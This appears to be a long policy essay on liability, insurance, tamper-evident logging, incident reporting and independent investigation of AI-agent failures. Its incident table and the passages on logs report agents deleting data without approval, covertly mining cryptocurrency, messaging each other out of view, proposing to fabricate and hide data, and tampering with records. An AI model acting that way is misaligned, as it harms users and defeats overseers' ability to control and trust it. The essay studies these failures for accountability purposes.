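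Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber objects to any duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. Another group supporting Tesla argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punishing the company makes no sense when the jury found the driver primarily responsible.

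The verdict partly answers the concern about moral crumple zones, because the jury faulted Tesla's design and marketing even though McGee had made an obvious mistake. But a jury's verdict sets no precedent, and this one relied heavily on what Tesla had told its customers. McGee also chose his car, unlike a dispatcher who has to use the agent her employer picked. Even if the appeal fails, the case will offer little guidance on agents that destroy data or money without injuring anyone.

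A software supplier may be its customers' agent in the legal sense, meaning that it acts on their behalf. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination after he applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used its screening software and they all rejected him. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the claim go ahead, because employers might have delegated to Workday the job of rejecting applicants. The ruling suggests that a supplier can take on some of its customers' legal duties along with their work, but the judge did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

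In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its AI shopping agent out of customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. The judge thought Amazon was likely to win because the agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. The order concerned access, so it doesn't show who pays when an agent with permission from both the customer and the site buys the wrong thing.

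### California removes an excuse

California's AB 316, a law in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system. If they are sued over harm the system allegedly caused, they cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously.

This stops defendants from using the supposed responsibility gap as a defence, but they can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the fault. Suppose PocketOS had sued the maker of the agent that deleted its database. The maker could not argue that the agent chose to delete the database, but it could argue that nobody could have expected the agent to find a powerful access token in an unrelated file, and that PocketOS should not have left one there. The argument about what could have been expected is close to the one the law bans, and courts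 will have to decide where the boundary lies.

AB 316 also creates no new ground for a claim. PocketOS would still have to prove negligence, a defect or a broken contract.

### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), explicitly lists software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, so older rules normally cover an agent that the city bought in 2025.

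Under the new rules, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how other products connected to it could foreseeably affect it. A supplier that knew its agent would depend on a vehicle feed would therefore struggle to argue that a stalled feed was not its concern.

The family must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the family has a plausible case, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence. If the supplier refuses, the court presumes a defect. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The supplier can then try to prove otherwise, for example by showing that the man would probably have died anyway.

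The directive also prevents the supplier from using its contract with the city, which covers only faults in the model, to limit what it owes an injured person. A mistake by a third party, such as the dispatcher's failure to cancel the move, does not reduce the supplier's liability to the family either.

In *Benavides*, a similar rule would have made Tesla liable for the whole $129 million in compensation instead of its $42.6 million share, although it could have tried to recover some of that from the driver. (European courts usually award far less.) Such a rule protects victims when the other party at fault cannot pay, and it gives suppliers less to gain from blaming an operator.

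The developer of the underlying language model can also be liable if the model was a defective component. The directive usually does not apply to deployers, but a hospital counts as a manufacturer if it builds an agent for its own use, or if it substantially modifies an agent and puts it into service.

Suppliers still have a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Finland plans to exclude this defence and Germany to keep it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A supplier's argument that nobody could have predicted its agent's behaviour should be weak when a known flaw, such as acting on out-of-date data, explains the failure, even if the particular action was a surprise. Suppliers are also normally not liable for defects that arise after the sale, unless the cause is an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update,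 that was within their control.

### Whom the directive leaves out

Most of the real agent failures described so far would fall outside these rules. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used solely for work, or loss of data they do not use for work. A user whose agent wiped her family photographs could have a claim, but PocketOS could not, because it is a company and used its database for work. A customer whose agent sent money to the wrong account could not claim either, because the rules cover financial loss only when it results from one of these kinds of damage.

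A product liability claim by Hugging Face against OpenAI would fail for two reasons. First, companies cannot bring such claims. Second, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, and OpenAI could probably argue this about agents it was still testing. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have drawn attention to harm caused during testing.

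Many member states are also slow to write the directive into national law, which they must do by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith counted only three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania). Twelve others had drafts, and five had shown no public progress. Austria published a draft in October but had sent no bill to parliament, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). Private parties generally cannot enforce a directive against each other until it becomes national law, so a family in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old rules or sue the state for the delay.

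A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people bring claims based on fault, including claims against deployers. It would have let courts order the disclosure of information about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

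Some members of the European Parliament want to revive AI liability rules. At a debate in October 2026, Socialists and Greens argued that AI companies should be liable like other manufacturers, and one Green member asked for rules that also cover testing and development. The centre-right replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). That is a fair warning against adding laws before the existing ones apply, but it misses the critics' point, because the fines possible under the AI Act do not compensate anyone.

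### What the AI Act requires, and when

For high-risk systems, the AI Act sets duties that apply before anything goes wrong. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires such systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including faults in their surroundings. Backups or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. The Act's "resilience" is closer to robustness, because it concerns how developers prepare a system rather than whether a dispatch room can adapt or recover. A permission check that relies on the same feed as the agent would be hard to defend under this article.

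Article 14 requires developers to enable human overseers to recognise their own tendency to rely too much on the system, to override the system, and to stop it in a safe state (text published by activeMind.legal).

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers themselves must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A dispatcher with sixty seconds and a caller on the line hardly has that support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes the division of responsibility for over-reliance between developers and deployers as asymmetric. A city could train its dispatchers to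 watch for over-reliance and still have no way to fix a screen that encourages it.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Stand-alone systems, such as a dispatch agent, must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in products already covered by EU safety rules must comply from 2 August 2028.

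The delay weakens the liability rules too. Under the product directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered. Articles 14 and 15 could probably count as such requirements, but not before December 2027. The new liability rules will therefore apply to a new dispatch agent for almost a year before those articles do.

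Many agents will stay outside these duties even then. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The 2026 amendment also narrowed the definition of "safety component", which determines whether some systems are high-risk. A component now qualifies only if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. An agent sold only to make a water network more efficient might not qualify, although its mistakes could cut off the supply.

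### Should careful companies pay?

Under fault-based liability, a company pays only if it was careless, whereas under strict liability it pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. The EU directive lies between the two, because the claimant must prove a defect but not carelessness.

Suppose a company's refund agent makes errors that cost customers $5,000 a month. A check that costs $1,000 would reduce this to $1,500. A second check, for another $1,000, would save only $300 more, so a sensible company buys only the first. It will do so under either liability rule, as long as courts can tell which checks are worthwhile.

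The rules differ in who bears the remaining $1,500. Suppose the agent brings the company $2,000 a month, or $1,000 after paying for the check. Under a fault rule the company pays nothing more, so it keeps the agent, even though customers lose $1,500 and the agent does more harm than good. Under strict liability the company would have to pay the $1,500, so it would switch the agent off. The economist Steven Shavell made this argument in 1980, and it matters for agents because they make it cheap to do more of a risky activity.

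Strict liability also encourages precautions whose absence a court might overlook. A judge can see that a company had no permission check, but may not notice that nobody had tested the agent with a stalled feed. The product directive's preamble, as Lexaris reproduces it, calls liability without fault "the sole means" of fairly sharing the risks of modern technology.

The best argument for fault-based liability is that strict liability makes a company pay for all the harm its agent does, though the company may earn little from the good. Suppose a dispatch agent prevents 30 deaths a year and causes 10. Under strict liability, the supplier pays for the 10 deaths. If the city cannot pay a price that reflects the 30 deaths prevented, the supplier may withdraw, and 20 more people would then die each year. Under a fault rule, a careful supplier could stay. A fault rule also gives deployers, who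 set the agent's permissions, more reason to be careful than they would have if suppliers paid for everything.

Research on medical devices gives some support to both sides. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that when US states limited doctors' liability, inventors patented fewer medical devices, which suggests that liability can create demand for safer technology. In a separate study, they found that inventors patented far fewer new implants after lawsuits against companies that made plastics for implants rose suddenly in the early 1990s, although patents on the plastics hardly changed. Implants were a small market for the plastics companies, and some stopped supplying implant makers. Developers of general-purpose language models could do the same to hospitals by banning medical use that earns them little and exposes them to large claims.

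Liability has mixed effects on openness. Under a fault rule, an engineer's memo about a weakness can become proof that the company knew of it, so managers have a reason not to ask for the memo. Strict liability weakens that reason, but any liability gives a company a reason to keep quiet about harm that victims haven't traced to it. Under the EU directive, courts presume a defect when a supplier withholds evidence, which makes silence riskier once someone sues. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed outside a business, so volunteers can publish code without taking on this liability, but a company that builds the code into its agent does take it on.

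On balance, strict liability seems right for harm to people who had no contract with anyone involved and could do nothing to protect themselves. Liability based on fault or contract is better suited to losses between businesses, because a business can keep its own backups and negotiate over who pays. That argument is weaker for a small firm that has to accept a large supplier's standard terms.

Neither rule does much to deter a company that can't pay the full damages. A start-up with $1 million in assets loses the same amount whether the court orders it to pay $1 million or $100 million, and in the second case the victims don't receive most of what they are owed.

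### Insurance

Insurance can pay for losses that a start-up cannot afford, and insurers can reward precautions with lower premiums. If an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 million loss, the premium must be at least $20,000. If keeping backups in a separate account halved that chance, the company could save $10,000 a year, provided the insurer took the lower risk into account.

Agents are difficult to insure because their failures may come all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $2 million loss. If their failures are independent, the insurer pays about ten claims a year, or $20 million. If they all use the same model and fail together, it pays nothing in most years and $2 billion in one year out of a hundred. The average annual cost is the same, but the second pattern could bankrupt the insurer. Insurers also have little claims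 history from which to estimate the 1%.

Some insurers are excluding AI from their policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. A deployer could therefore renew its policy and discover only after an accident that it no longer covers the agent.

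Other insurers sell AI cover separately. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded to insure agents, tests them against its own standard before insuring them. In February 2026 the voice-technology company ElevenLabs announced that it had obtained such cover. This testing could reward safer designs, but it has to cover more than the model. In the dispatch room the feed failed although the forecast was sound, so a policy that pays only when the model's accuracy falls might have paid nothing.

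### A deposit that pays out automatically

In October 2026, Hua and colleagues proposed a faster way to compensate users. The company that provides an agent makes a promise that a program can check, such as "no payment above $500", and backs it with a deposit in a smart contract, a program on a public blockchain that releases money under fixed rules. Software records each of the agent's tool calls and registers digital fingerprints of the records, so the provider cannot secretly change them later. A user who suspects a broken promise files a claim with a small deposit. An independent verifier then runs the check, and the contract pays a fixed sum if the agent broke the promise.

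If the provider does not hand over its records within three days, the user wins. Usually, it is the victim who has to get evidence from the company they are claiming against.

The researchers considered how such promises might have applied to nine reported incidents.

| Promise | Incident | What the records could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before destroying anything | Replit's agent deleted a database | The deletion, if Replit had listed the database tool as destructive |
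| | An OpenClaw agent deleted a Meta safety director's emails | Each unapproved deletion, if the agent used an email tool |
| | An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol deleted a user's home folder | An unapproved command, but not which files it would delete |
| Stay within set limits | Alibaba's ROME agent opened a hidden connection and mined cryptocurrency | The connection, if a tool recorded its destination |
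| | OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a software store | The messages, if the promise allowed only reading |
| Pay only approved recipients, up to a cap | An attacker tricked Grok into triggering a transfer worth about $150,000 | The forbidden payment |
| | The agent Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger tokens worth about $450,000 | The forbidden payment |
| Send data only to approved places | An OpenAI agent in training uploaded a workbook to a public site | The upload, if a tool recorded its destination |
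| None fits | An agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | The text, but not whether it was defamatory |

These are judgements after the fact, and most depend on records that the real systems may not have kept. In tests on three benchmarks, the method detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one and raised false alarms in about 7% of clean runs. It caught 399 of 427 such runs (93%) on a benchmark of planted attacks, but only 52 of 282 (18%) on the other two, which cover customer service and office work. That 52 rose to 167 (59%) when the team changed the software to record more, for example by having agents ask for permission in a form that a program could read. Three language models voted on which runs in those two benchmarks contained a violation, and people agreed with the result in 51 of 60 sampled runs.

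Despite its name, the scheme is closer to a deposit than to insurance, because each provider funds its own payouts and providers don't pool their risk. Hua and colleagues did not work out how large the payouts or the reserve should be. In their example the reserve covers ten claims, so if a faulty update led a provider to break its promise to fifty users, forty would have to wait for the provider to add money. A dishonest provider could also trigger violations in its own sessions and empty the reserve before real users claim.

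The payout is fixed, so it may not match the loss, and only someone registered for the session can claim it. If an agent deleted a company's database, the company might be paid within days, but customers waiting at a rental counter would receive nothing from the deposit. The family of the man in the north would not qualify either and would still have to go to court.

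## Records, investigations and learning from failure

The family's case and the council's hearing would both depend heavily on the records about 18:10 that evening. To answer for an agent's action, an organisation needs to know which agent and version acted, who authorised it and what permissions it had. It also needs a record of the data the agent read, the actions it took, any approvals, and what changed as a result.

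### A log from the dispatch room

Suppose the software around the city's agent had kept this log:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 18:10:02 | Dispatch agent 3.2 starts a cycle under permission set 14, which the head of operations approved on 2 March |
| 18:10:03 | Agent reads vehicle feed. North: number 4 idle, number 7 idle (last update 18:07:01) |
| 18:10:05 | Agent requests an order to move number 4 south |
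| 18:10:05 | Permission check passes. Idle in the north after the move: 1. Source: vehicle feed |
| 18:10:06 | Order goes to number 4 |
| 18:10:07 | Notice appears on screen 2, with 60 seconds to cancel |
| 18:11:07 | No response |
| 18:11:20 | Number 4 changes from "idle" to "moving" |

An investigator could learn from these eight lines that Number 7's status was three minutes old, that the check relied on the same feed as the agent, and that the head of operations had approved the permissions.

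The log contains only what was in the feed, so investigators would need the crew's radio log to establish that number 7 had a patient. Emails and design documents might show why the supplier ran the check on the feed and whether an engineer had objected. Investigators would need a doctor to judge whether the man would have lived.

The entry at 18:11:07 is the easiest to misread. Without the phone records, a reader could take "No response" to mean that the dispatcher looked at the move and let it pass, when she never saw the notice. A log that recorded her silence as approval would make it easier to blame her.

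The log also doesn't record why the agent chose to move number 4. Someone could ask the agent the next morning, but it would generate a new explanation, which might not match what produced the decision.

The insurance scheme that Hua and colleagues propose uses a recorder at the shared point in the software through which agents usually send all their tool calls. There it can log each tool's name, its inputs and the result it reported. The recorder ties each approval to one exact action, so permission to send Alice an email does not cover a different recipient or a changed message. Many agents now leave such permissions in ordinary conversation, where a program cannot reliably find them. Recording permissions and other security details in a fixed form raised the scheme's overall detection rate to 79.8%.

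The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically when its postponed requirements take effect. Detailed logs also create privacy risks. The dispatch room's logs would contain callers' medical details, so the city would have to limit who can read the logs and how long it keeps them.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent's own account is weak evidence. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback, and Hua and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent that, during training, wrote a summary proposing to invent missing historical data and hide this from the user. Even an honest agent can report only what it detected. The dispatch agent, for example, would have reported that the north still had an ambulance free.

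An agent that has broken a rule may try to change the record of it. As with backups, software that the agent does not control should write the log to a separate account, where the agent cannot edit or delete entries.

The company that runs the agent also has a motive to change the log, because it may face a claim. Under the insurance scheme, the software therefore sends the user a signed digital fingerprint after every entry. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from all the entries so far, so a later change to any of them would produce a different code. This lets the user prove that someone changed the log, even if the user hasn't kept a copy of it.

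A fingerprint cannot prove that an entry was true when it was written. It would preserve the false statement that number 7 was idle. The scheme also works only if the company installed the recorder properly and no agent can bypass it.

### What incident collections show

Eleven days before Crane lost his data, a Railway customer lost data in the same way. If Crane had read about that incident, he might have checked what his access token could do. Public collections of incidents exist partly to pass on such warnings.

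In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe a collection of 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press. Every record needs a source they could retrieve and a quotation from it that supports the claim.

The registry separates realised harm, where someone suffered a consequence, from demonstrated harm, where someone showed only that it could happen. Replit's deletion of Lemkin's database counts as realised harm. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, which counts as demonstrated harm because nobody documented harm to a customer.

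| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw disclosed to those who could fix it | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realised harm. This share is a poor measure of how dangerous agents are, because it depends on how many flaws and demonstrations researchers publish. If they published 200 more demonstrations, it would drop to 27% without any agent becoming safer.

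A single prolific publisher can change the measured rate of harm. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 24% involve realised harm. That share rises to 31% without one security researcher's website, and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

The registry also provides little evidence that requiring human approval reduces harm. In the same group of records, realised harm appears in 8% of those where a person had to approve the agent's actions and in 54% of those where the agent was fully autonomous. But nearly all the records with an approval step are disclosed flaws or demonstrations, which rarely involve realised harm. When Kumar and colleagues used the whole registry and gave each level of autonomy the same mix of sources, the figures became 41% and 45%. These figures are also uncertain, since only two of the 336 records combine an approval step with a real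 attack or failure.

Collections like this are better at showing what testers have missed. The researchers compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. All of those tests involve an attacker, but 92 of the failures in the registry, including Replit's, did not. An organisation that tested its agent only against attacks would not have tested for the kind of mistake that deleted Lemkin's database.

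A bank can't use the registry to decide which safeguards to buy. The sources for 390 of the 487 records give no information on how any safeguard performed, and organisations seldom publicise disasters that safeguards prevented. The researchers searched in English, and the second person to check the records could see the first person's labels. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

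### Who has to report

Most public collections of incidents contain only what companies, victims or researchers choose to reveal. Several laws now require incident reports, but few cover the organisations that deploy AI agents.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Developers of those models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
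| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Mainly developers of those systems | Usually 15 days, or 10 after a death | In practice from December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

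If the match-day failure happened in the EU today and the man died, the AI Act would not yet require anyone to report it as an incident with a high-risk system. Older laws require some failures to be reported, whether an agent or a person made the mistake. EU banks must report a major IT failure within 24 hours of discovering it. European data protection law treats the accidental loss of personal data as a breach, which organisations must normally report within 72 hours. All fifty US states have laws on notifying people whose personal data has been exposed.

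California's law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The intrusion at Hugging Face injured nobody, so any duty to report it under this law would probably have depended on the deception clause, and lawyers could dispute at length whether that clause applied. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, but these may be too general to warn another company about a particular weakness.

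### Six days at OpenAI

When a company reports to a regulator, it gives its own version of events. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. It also invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Their investigation is a useful test of how independent invited outsiders can be.

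Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, rather than the two days originally planned. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that the data was incomplete, and for the third visit OpenAI provided a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. Without that visit, they would have seen less than a quarter of the transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but it could have refused.

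OpenAI let the outside reviewers examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. The seven agreed questions all concerned the models, their instructions, the test and the agents' actions. OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope. The reviewers therefore had no mandate to find out why staff let the test continue in June, the question that matters most for OpenAI's accountability.

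OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except for the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers say they marked every removal that was important to their conclusions. One marked removal concerned how the main model had been trained and used, so readers cannot judge whether its training helped cause the behaviour.

The researchers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words), so they needed AI help and used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They could not rule out that it had misled them. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that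 they warned this could weaken the investigation.

They admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions, and nothing shows that they softened any of them, but readers cannot tell which decisions were affected.

METR had asked for much more in a proposal published soon after OpenAI disclosed the incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR accepts that this could take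 weeks or months. Singh adds that investigators need to be able to examine the company's decisions, and need access that the company cannot withdraw because it dislikes their conclusions.

### Investigators who need no invitation

Air accident investigators already have most of what investigators of AI failures would need. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes must investigate, solely to prevent further accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand records and interview witnesses. Airlines and manufacturers contribute technical experts but cannot send lawyers, and they do not control the final report. The NTSB is independent of the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, so it can criticise the regulator too. However, it cannot make anyone adopt its recommendations.

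The NTSB also investigated the Uber crash in Tempe and concluded that the driver's distraction was the probable cause, but it faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. Investigators with a wide remit can therefore identify an organisation's part in a failure even when the courts deal only with an individual's part, as they did in Tempe.

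AI companies have begun to let outsiders work inside them before anything goes wrong. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff can use company equipment and internal tools, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company cannot veto what they publish.

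Redaction can matter a great deal even without a veto, as an early result shows. In November, METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence showed.

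OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named the four groups in the pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

One group's published terms support that description. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the group's staff will have six weeks and access to "a handful" of models. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for further access. Transluce can publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals, but not results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model that did most to cause the Hugging Face incident was an internal prototype, so the public would not see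 Transluce's findings about a model like that, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive them in full.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement, with six people at OpenAI for four months and the right to explain publicly the limits of their work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo was already using that right by early December, when it said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users.

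Embedded evaluators are already inside the company when something goes wrong, which gives them an advantage over air accident investigators, who arrive after the crash. An evaluator at OpenAI in late May might have heard about the agents' messages and asked who else knew. But these evaluators depend on the company for their access, and sometimes for their funding. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are still no standards for what evaluators may see or how they report, and no settled way to pay for their work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has a reason to want AI to look safe. A proposed US law, the FRONTIER Act, would make independent verification mandatory, and OpenAI supports that part of it, as Singh notes. Evaluators would then not have to worry about being invited back, provided that the company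 could not choose its own verifier.

### Punishing and learning

Investigators with full access still rely on people to tell them what they know, and those who know most about a failure are often the ones who could be punished for it. If the dispatcher expects to lose her job, she has a reason not to mention that she never reads the agent's notices when she is on the phone. If she stays silent, the city misses the most useful fact she has. Promising her immunity whatever she did would get the city that fact, but it may then be unable to punish real carelessness.

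A simplified comparison shows when reporting a mistake is in someone's interest:

penalty after reporting < chance of discovery × penalty for hiding it

Suppose an engineer at a bank realises that he gave an agent permission to delete backups. The mistake has caused no harm yet, and reporting it would cost him a $5,000 bonus. If he quietly corrects it instead, there is a 5% chance that someone will find out and he will lose his job, which he values at $60,000. Hiding the mistake therefore has an expected cost of $3,000, which is less than the cost of reporting it, so he says nothing.

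The bank could remove the penalty for reporting. It could also log every change to permissions in a place that engineers cannot edit. If that raises the chance of discovery to 50%, hiding the mistake costs the engineer $30,000 on average, so he does better to report it even if he loses his bonus. An organisation with good records therefore needs to offer less immunity. People do not calculate this precisely, and shame can keep them quiet even when there is no penalty.

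Aviation adopted partial immunity after a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The FAA set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports, from which it removes names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection does not extend to crimes or accidents.

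Many organisations now call this balance a just culture. In David Marx's 2001 version for hospitals, managers console someone who made an honest mistake, coach someone who has drifted into a risky habit, and punish someone who knowingly took an unjustifiable risk. Grigorev's over-reliance on his agent looks like a risky habit. An engineer who switched off a permission check to finish early, knowing what it protected, would deserve punishment. Cases between these two are harder to judge, and the manager who judges them may also have set the deadline the engineer was trying to meet.

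Software companies often hold blameless reviews, which the engineer John Allspaw popularised at the online marketplace Etsy in 2012. Reviewers assume that people acted sensibly given what they knew, and ask why the mistake made sense at the time. For OpenAI's decision of 27 June, they would ask what the on-call staff had learned about the agents, how many similar alerts they had handled, and what their instructions said about stopping a test.

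There is good evidence that protecting people who report mistakes leads to more reports. In 2001, Denmark gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity for most mistakes. In the first year, its air traffic service received 980 reports, up from 15 the year before. Many concerned minor matters, but reports of aircraft coming too close together also rose, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Denmark made reporting compulsory at the same time, so immunity may not explain the whole increase. In 1996, Amy Edmondson found that better-led hospital nursing teams had higher recorded rates of drug errors, apparently because their members were more willing to talk about them.

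A rise in reports does not prove that accidents have fallen. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA's scheme carries a warning that its reports cannot show how often incidents happen. Adopting a policy is also easier than changing what staff expect. In national surveys of US hospitals, the share of answers indicating that mistakes would not be held against staff rose only from about 43% in 2007 to 47% in 2018, although just culture had become a popular idea by then.

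Critics object that blameless review can shield companies, because if a review concludes that "the process failed", nobody has to answer for the process. Legal protections can add to the problem. A 2005 US law generally prevents plaintiffs from using the safety analyses that hospitals prepare for specialist safety organisations. This makes hospitals more candid, but families' lawyers complain that some hospitals use the protection to withhold facts the families need. The law does leave patients' ordinary medical records available.

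That exception suggests a reasonable way to separate protected statements from records to be shared in cases involving AI agents. The city could promise not to use the dispatcher's statement to the review against her, while giving the council and the family the log, the contract and the permission settings. The city then couldn't hide a fact by mentioning it in a confidential meeting. The protection should cover individuals, not the organisation. A pilot who reports to NASA may escape a fine, but the airline still owes compensation to any passenger it injures.

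Senior managers can also ask for a blameless review, but the argument for protecting them is weaker because they had more time and more control. The head of operations approved permission set 14 in March and had months to ask what would happen if the feed stalled. Managers also have a duty to explain such decisions to the council, and a promise of confidentiality would prevent that.
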